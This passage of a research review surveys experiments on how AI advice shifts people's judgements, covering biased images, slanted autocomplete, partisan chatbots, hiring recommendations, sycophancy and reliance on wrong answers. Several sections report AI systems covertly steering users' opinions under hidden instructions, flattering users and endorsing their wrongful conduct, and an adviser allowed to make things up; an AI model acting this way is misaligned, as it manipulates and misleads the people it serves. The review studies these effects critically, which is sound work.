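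Participants followed recommendations about men less often when these broke the stereotype than when they fitted it, but followed recommendations about women equally often in both cases.

These experiments measure what people choose while the advice is on the screen. A participant who clicks the highlighted words to save effort would count as more biased, or as having reversed their bias, without having changed their mind. The results are good evidence that biased advice affects the decisions people make with it, which is already harmful if the decision is whom to promote. They don't show whether people are any more biased the next day, or even when they judge the next face without advice. The reversal is encouraging for anyone who wants to use counter-stereotyped output as a remedy, but it has the same limitation.

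### Stereotyped pictures that had no measurable effect

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, tested whether seeing AI-generated pictures changes people's implicit bias for at least a few minutes afterward. Their 1,881 participants believed they were trying out a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list, saw four pictures for each, and rated how many looked like real photographs. Twelve prompts named occupations, six of them stereotypically male (such as physicist) and six stereotypically female (such as nurse). The pictures came from a later version of Stable Diffusion, and the researchers controlled how many women and men each participant saw. A baseline group saw only objects such as books and phones.

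Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who links men with brilliance will sort faster when words such as "genius" share a key with words for men than when they share one with words for women. A score of zero means no difference in speed, and a higher score means a stronger association of men with brilliance.

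| Pictures of each occupation | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (objects only) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None (test only) | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three fit the stereotype, one random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four reverse the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score. People who saw them scored slightly lower than those who saw objects, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The study had about 165 people in each group, enough to make a moderate effect unlikely. A small increase is still possible, but the margin of error for the fully stereotyped pictures limits it to 0.16 standard deviations, compared with an effect of 0.46 for the financial-manager pictures.

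The evidence that pictures reversing the stereotype lower the score is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In Study 1, they lowered it from 0.20 to 0.10. In Study 2, the reduction was barely significant compared with people who only took the test, and not significant compared with people who saw objects. In Study 3, it disappeared. The average across the three studies, weighted by group size, was about 0.16 for people who saw objects and about 0.13 for people who saw reversed stereotypes, a difference that could be due to chance.

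Sim and colleagues also asked people directly whether they thought men were more likely to be brilliant, and the pictures didn't affect their answers. But the more often people said they used image generators, the more they agreed with the stereotype. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure could be responsible, but acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

### Why the results differ

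Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure may be too little to change an association that is already strong. Scores averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.34, so plenty of participants scored far above the average, and the test could still have registered a stronger association. A more plausible explanation is that people have seen male physicists and female nurses all their lives, and they learn nothing new from a few dozen more pictures. Hardly anyone has firm views about the average mood of 12 faces, so participants in that experiment had little to rely on besides the network's answers. The study by Allan and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because its participants did start with a gender bias and it grew, but that result covers only the choices they made while they could see the advice.

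The type of measure probably matters too, but the difference between implicit and explicit bias can't be the whole explanation, since Sim and colleagues found no change in either. Their tests were also less closely related to the pictures. Participants saw physicists and nurses, then answered questions or sorted words about brilliance, whereas Glickman and Sharot showed people financial managers and then asked them to pick out a financial manager. If bias from AI is this specific, Ruth's drafts might change which of her workers she calls a leader without affecting what she thinks about men and women in general. An experiment could check this by showing everyone the same pictures, then testing them on both the job pictured and a broader trait such as brilliance.

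The studies also differed in the amount of exposure. Participants in the study by Sim and colleagues saw 48 pictures of people at work, once each, while judging whether the pictures looked real. Participants in the financial-manager experiment saw 300 pictures, all of the same occupation. In the faces experiment, people answered "sad" only 50.7% of the time in the first block with the network, so if the researchers had stopped there, they would also have found almost no effect.

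Even the longer sessions were short compared with a year of using an assistant at work. None of the experiments that found people taking on an AI's bias retested them on another day, and Glickman and Sharot say they don't know whether the effect lasts. The closest evidence comes from search engines. PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024) describes an experiment by Douglas Guilbeault and others in which some people worked with pictures found online and others with text. Those who worked with pictures showed stronger gender stereotypes on a word-sorting test, and still did three days later. So the effects of a single session with search results can last for days, but the experiment compared pictures with text, not biased pictures with unbiased ones.

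The size of the bias in these experiments is another reason for caution. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about one kind of sample every time, and in the experiments by Allan and colleagues, the strongest advice matched or reversed the stereotype for every face. The researchers planted those biases. By contrast, a released model produced the financial-manager pictures from a neutral prompt, and newer image generators still tend toward stereotypes. For *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), raters scored how stereotyped pictures were on a scale from 0 to 5. Pictures from neutral prompts averaged 3.2, compared with 3.8 when the prompt asked for the stereotype and 1.6 when it asked for the opposite. Bias in text can be much subtler, and none of these experiments tested whether people pick up a bias as small as the age difference in ChatGPT's CVs.

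## Experiments on people: opinions and hiring decisions

Opinions about public policy are harder to score than judgements about sets of faces, because there is usually no right answer. Researchers instead measure how far people move towards an AI's position, compared with people who worked without AI or with a neutral version of it.

### Writing with a slanted autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to produce arguments for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those writing alone to write a paragraph supporting that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

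Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the group that wrote alone, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

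In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's didn't change.

Few participants noticed the slant. Roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their views.

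Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the autocomplete shifted opinions more than the list did partly because people put its biased arguments into their own essays, and people tend to adjust their opinions to match what they have written. But about 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They may have put the same ideas in their own words. Or the suggestions may have worked better because they appeared just when people were looking for something to say, while a list is easy to skim. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

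*Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of writing with an opinionated assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with. The assistant still influenced them because it chose which ideas they considered. This is why checking each draft against her notes gives Ruth little protection.

### Asking a partisan chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, each person played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a plan to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and made a final decision.

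| Average change in share of the budget | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 points | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 points | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are large changes after a conversation that typically took about five messages. Only the Republicans' cut to veterans' services could easily be due to chance. In Fisher and colleagues' own figures, the largest budget changes came from people paired with a chatbot with opposing politics, which contradicts their statement that people whose chatbot shared their politics shifted even more.

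The second task was about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage) and a 1900 law on the wildlife trade. People mostly used the chatbot as a search engine, and 81% began by asking what the topic was. In five of eight comparisons, the opinions of people who used a slanted chatbot moved towards its slant, relative to those of people who used the neutral one. In two of the other three, the liberal chatbot had no extra effect because the neutral one also moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction.

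The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. The conservative one, for instance, talked more about security. Of the people with a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias protected them. The comparison included only about 100 people who had noticed the bias, and they may have done so because their chatbot was more blatant. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that warnings about autocomplete didn't work. People who said they knew more about AI than average seemed slightly less affected, but only some of the tests showed this, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis.

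### Choosing whom to interview

Employers often have a person make the final decision as a safeguard against biased software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Each person had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated their race. The fifth man was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

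Participants did the first round without AI, then three more in random order with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The "AI" was a set of prepared recommendations. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates. They reversed the direction of the bias for half of the participants.

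| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | High-status jobs: people do | Low-status jobs: AI favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
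| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices closely followed the recommendations, whether the AI favoured white or non-white candidates. The difference between their choices and the AI's was significant only when the AI was completely one-sided, and even then it was small. People who called the recommendations poor were also affected. For high-status jobs, they were about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones than when they had no AI.

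In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), two of the researchers argue that these results show a serious threat to people's ability to decide for themselves. Their argument assumes that participants' choices without AI reflected their own beliefs and values. But the researchers had designed the four serious candidates to be equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer any of them, and the AI's advice was a convenient way to break the tie. The experiment shows that a biased AI can decide close calls, which is a problem because many applicants are close calls. It doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because the AI told them to. The researchers also didn't test whether people kept favouring the same group after the recommendations stopped.

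Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before screening the CVs. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13%. The figure comes from comparisons such as how often people favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no single comparison was. The pattern also combines rounds with and without AI, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without making them less likely to follow the AI.

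### Assistants that agree with the user

An assistant can also affirm a bias that the user already has. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that she passed over Anna for supervisor because Anna "seemed too soft", and asks whether that was reasonable. The assistant doesn't need to have learned a stereotype about women to reply that her concern is understandable, because Ruth has supplied one. Such a reply would be an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted.

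Models' tendency to agree with users probably comes in part from the ratings used in training. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) attributes it to preference tuning. Under Slocum and colleagues' formula, even a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with them could become a strong habit in the model. The skew would then come from the raters rather than from the text the model first learned from.

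Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models' rate was 47 percentage points higher. Many replies took no clear position and were excluded. The final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, puts the average difference at 49%, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

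The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because random guessing would produce about the same rate. To separate sycophancy from poor judgement, we would also need to know how often the models sided with posters whom readers had judged not to be in the wrong.

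Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes. Half read GPT-4o's actual reply, which took their side, and the others read a rewritten version that told them they were wrong. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

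| Agreeing chatbot compared with disagreeing chatbot, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How right people thought they were | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.5 | −0.5 |

In both experiments, people rated the agreeing chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The Decoder reports that the *Science* version covers three experiments with 2,405 people, and that the effect was no weaker when the chatbot had a machine-like tone or when participants were told that the reply came from an AI.

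These two experiments compared the agreeing chatbot with a critical one and had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much the agreeing chatbot raised people's sense of being right and how much the critical one lowered it. In the second experiment, the researchers also looked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to change their minds. The imagined disputes can at least be compared with the verdict of Reddit's readers, and people who read GPT-4o's unaltered replies ended up further from that verdict than people who read the critical ones.

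*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a task with a correct answer. People tried to discover a rule about numbers, which was "even numbers", with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was set to confirm their guesses, their confidence rose by 9.5 points on average, and by just as much among those who never found the rule. When it was set to disconfirm them, confidence fell by 20.6 points. An unmodified GPT model affected confidence about as much as the confirming chatbot did, to within about 11 points. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary assistant can strengthen a confirmation bias, though only in a puzzle.

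People find this kind of bias hard to spot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots objective equally often. In three other experiments, described in Hedrih's (2026) *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, people regarded agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. They seem to have judged bias by how far a chatbot's views were from their own.

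Assistants that remember their users can adapt to them without being asked. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republicans or Democrats through its memory and settings. Its answers to eight questions on other topics then varied with the politics it had inferred. The researchers didn't test these answers on readers, so their effect on opinions is unknown. In principle, though, one model could push users with different politics further apart.

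### Do the results carry over to released models?

Researchers created most of these biases with explicit instructions and made them strong and consistent, which biases in released models rarely are. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), the same model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. People also choose what to discuss with an assistant, so they may never raise the subject on which it is biased.

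Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chat assistant from two commercial models and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The others kept the unmodified assistant. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

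| | Shift towards the AI's side | On a five-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.05 points |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.49 points |

The single conversation had an effect of half a point, ten times that of the eight weeks. This is close to the effect of the slanted autocomplete, so the weak eight-week result probably isn't because the participants were hard to persuade or the model was unpersuasive.

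Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. The researchers also estimated the effect on people who received the arguments because of the instructions. They divided the overall effect (0.034 standard deviations) by the share of such people (0.51) and got about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered few, but were no more persuaded.

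Even so, users of the secretly persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate the effect of a hidden slant on political opinions in everyday use, but the same study suggests that they are accurate for focused conversations. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a rosy view of it and others a balanced one. The rosy version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a shift from one focused task can last for weeks. The experiments on autocomplete and partisan chatbots did not test whether their effects lasted that long.

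Ruth's case is closer to the focused conversations in one respect. She rarely needs to discuss basic income, but every reference she writes is about a man or a woman, so a gender bias in the assistant could affect each one. The same goes for an employer who screens CVs with AI.

The strength of the bias in hiring tools depends on how employers use them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on matched applications. The oldest, GPT-3.5, invited white applicants 2.1 points more often than Black applicants. The newer models either showed no gap or favoured Black applicants, by at most 3 points. This is far from the 74% in the hiring experiment, which also came from real models. Those models ranked CVs, and the researchers looked at who reached the top 10%. When CVs are almost equally good, a tiny difference in score is enough to decide their order, but it would seldom change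 a yes-or-no decision about a single applicant. This probably explains part of the contrast, though the models and tests also differed in other ways. An employer who interviews only the top of a ranked list could therefore get strongly biased recommendations from a weakly biased model.

A few experiments have tested how people are affected by models that nobody had instructed to be biased. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or Wikipedia text about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* reports that the summaries influenced readers' opinions, and quotes a description of the effects as "modest". These effects are relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own.

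UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* found a larger effect in shopping. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to the summaries' more positive framing. Product choices are easier to influence than political opinions, since most people have no settled view of a product they have just come across.

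None of these experiments traced a bias from a language model's training data to its users. The researchers instructed a model to be biased, wrote its answers themselves, or used a released model unchanged. Glickman and Sharot did trace a bias from training data to users, but in an experiment with faces. To do the same for opinions, researchers would have to train two assistants on text that differed only in its slant, have people use one or the other for ordinary tasks, and compare the two groups' beliefs some weeks later.

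## Experiments on people: checking AI answers and thinking without AI

In the hiring experiment, people mostly followed the AI's recommendations, but the serious candidates were equally good, so there were few mistakes for a careful reader to catch. Researchers need questions with a right answer and an AI that is sometimes wrong to find out whether people check what it tells them. They have to take the AI away and test people alone to find out whether using it leaves them less able to think for themselves.

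### Tempting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using a test whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants answered seven reworded questions of this type. Most had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each question and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

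In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access opened it for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The table shows how many questions people got right, including questions for which they never opened the chatbot.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
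| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

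The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. Across all questions, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people opened the chatbot for 52.8% of those questions. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, when they opened it. So out of every 100 wrong answers that people read, they adopted about 80, but only about 27 of those replaced a right answer. Most of the others matched a mistake that the person would have made alone.

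That confirmation still makes people more confident. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Chatbot users who got more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

Whether following the chatbot was a mistake is also debatable. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people with the chatbot would get about 51% of the questions right, 5 points more than people without it. Participants had no reason to suspect tampering, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. They also recorded what people answered but not how closely they read the explanation, so someone who worked through it and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the last line. Oddly, they classify people who rejected wrong advice and found the right answer as having offloaded, though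 these people did the reasoning themselves.

The third experiment tested whether people could do better if they had a reason to. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. This is good evidence that people can check more than they usually do, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. But payment and feedback improved people's unaided answers more than their answers after wrong advice, so wrong advice left them 19 points below what they achieved alone, compared with 12 points for those who got neither.

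### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an AI answer available affects whether people do this. In five studies, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films and could leave any of them blank or write that they didn't know.

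The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy. People who have seen a film may remember such details, but few people write about them, so a model trained mostly on text is likely to make something up. The model in the studies, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle wrong but often answered the other questions correctly. The studies therefore measured how people treat bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

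In the first four studies listed below, people could ask for the AI's answer, while in the last it appeared automatically. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Study | "Don't know", without AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
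| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

News reports combined figures from different studies. For example, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, and the accuracy figures pool the groups in other studies that had no money at stake. The confidence figures come from Study 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from only 17% to 1%. No single group showed all three changes at the reported size, but the changes went in the same direction everywhere.

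The drop in "I don't know" answers is partly to be expected, because people who have just read an answer have something to write down, and wrong answers carried no penalty in the first two studies. The drop in correct answers is more worrying. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced correct answers that some of them would have given alone.

They also kept answering when it cost them money. Each answer won or lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, which comes to a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents. The money had some effect, since people asked for advice an average of 4.5 times out of six, compared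 with 5.3 when nothing was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up elsewhere, so they can't tell how those who rejected the advice decided to reject it. They also don't know whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People who use an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes have little chance to learn how good it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students that chance. Each student answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one or, in some experiments, argued for each half of the time. In the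 fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

Some students saw the right answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often the adviser changed the student's mind in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Right answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
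| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the right answers learned to rely less on the bad adviser. Those who didn't see them trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the last two come from a single experiment that randomly assigned which students got feedback, so the feedback probably made the difference.

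The students were somewhat critical of the adviser. In their first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, it persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Without feedback, students also rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one. They seem to have noticed a difference, but this didn't change how much they relied on the adviser.

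These rates are probably too high for ordinary assistants, because the researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. When the adviser only stated an answer, it changed the minds of 17% of confident students, compared with 42% when it had a conversation with them.

### From wrong answers to biased ones

Ruth never gets the kind of feedback that helped these students. After she signs a reference, nobody tells her that the draft should have mentioned the autumn delivery. These three sets of experiments are the closest evidence that people would fail to catch a model's bias. People often accepted bad advice that they could have rejected, became more confident because of it, and didn't learn to discount it unless someone showed them the right answers.

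A biased draft is also harder to catch than a false statement. Anyone can redo the bat-and-ball sum or look up a film, but checking the facts in the letter about Anna wouldn't reveal its bias, because every sentence is true. Stereotypes also resemble the tempting answers in Shaw and Nave's test, because many people would be inclined to give them without any help. If their result carries over, an assistant that repeats common stereotypes would often confirm what its users already think, so the rate at which they accept its drafts would overstate how often it changes their minds.

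But this argument combines experiments on bias with experiments on factual error, and none of the studies here measures both how much of an AI's bias people adopt and how much they check its answers. The hiring experiment's main result is which candidates people chose. The errors that Shaw and Nave studied had nothing to do with social groups.

To close this gap, a study could give people CVs and biased AI recommendations, record which CVs they open before deciding, and later have them choose among new candidates without AI. It could require a random half to read the CVs first. If that half still took on as much of the bias as the others, telling people to check more would do little good. The failed warnings about slanted autocomplete suggest this is a real possibility.

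### Three reasons for doing worse without AI

If people do worse once the AI is gone, there are at least three possible reasons.

Ruth's deputy may write poor references because he never got any practice. Or he may know how to weigh the notes but give up after five minutes because he is used to having a draft in seconds. Ruth had plenty of practice before the assistant came, so if she now does worse even when she tries hard, she has lost a skill. A low score can therefore reflect missed practice, lower persistence or lost skill, and each would need a different remedy.

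### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

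The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows the results on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, 307 people analysed | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
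| Fractions, 585 people analysed | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people analysed | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment almost certainly overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet this requirement by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people who failed a short test given before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in how often people skipped problems could be due to chance.

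In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. So even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would explain only about half of the drop in solving. The rest consists of wrong answers, which could come from less practice or from less effort on the problems people attempted.

Missed practice is a plausible explanation for many of these wrong answers. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Someone who copied the AI's answers got neither the practice nor the corrections. The experiments therefore don't show that AI took away an ability people already had. They also can't distinguish people who could no longer do the work from those who no longer wanted to, because the flat fee gave nobody a reason to try hard.

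### Asking for hints or for answers

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the 308 people who had AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the 77% and 7% for people who never had AI.

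People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't show that hints are harmless or that answers do the damage. People who ask for hints may also be better at solving problems alone. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the group that never had it. Ignoring an AI can't be much better practice than not having one, so most of this advantage must come from differences between the people. The four groups did about equally well on the test at the start, but that test had only three easy problems and may have missed such differences.

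Bastani and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) made a better comparison by assigning the kind of help at random. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths with plain GPT-4, without AI, or with a guarded version of GPT-4 that withheld solutions and gave hints designed by teachers. Contractor and Reyes (2026), who compare this study with others in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that pupils with plain GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without AI, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Pupils with the guarded version did about as well on the exam as those who practised without AI.

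This is stronger evidence that the form of help matters, although the two tutors differed in more than one way. The guarded one had the teachers' advice as well as a rule against giving solutions away. The exam measured how much pupils had learned from their practice, so the lower scores mean they learned less from it. It didn't test whether they had lost any maths they already knew.

### Students who learned more with AI

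Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in their experiment. They gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool, and about two thirds of them used the ChatGPT account provided. The other half could use the web and the library but not AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later to take another test and write a second essay, again without AI.

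| | Students without AI | Difference for students allowed AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test on the same day | 56.3% correct | +6.7 points |
| Test a week later | 49.5% correct | +5.1 points |

Both differences were statistically significant. Students who had been allowed AI also produced second essays that were better written and more relevant to the question, though the improvement in overall quality could be due to chance. Some of the same-day gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the gain.

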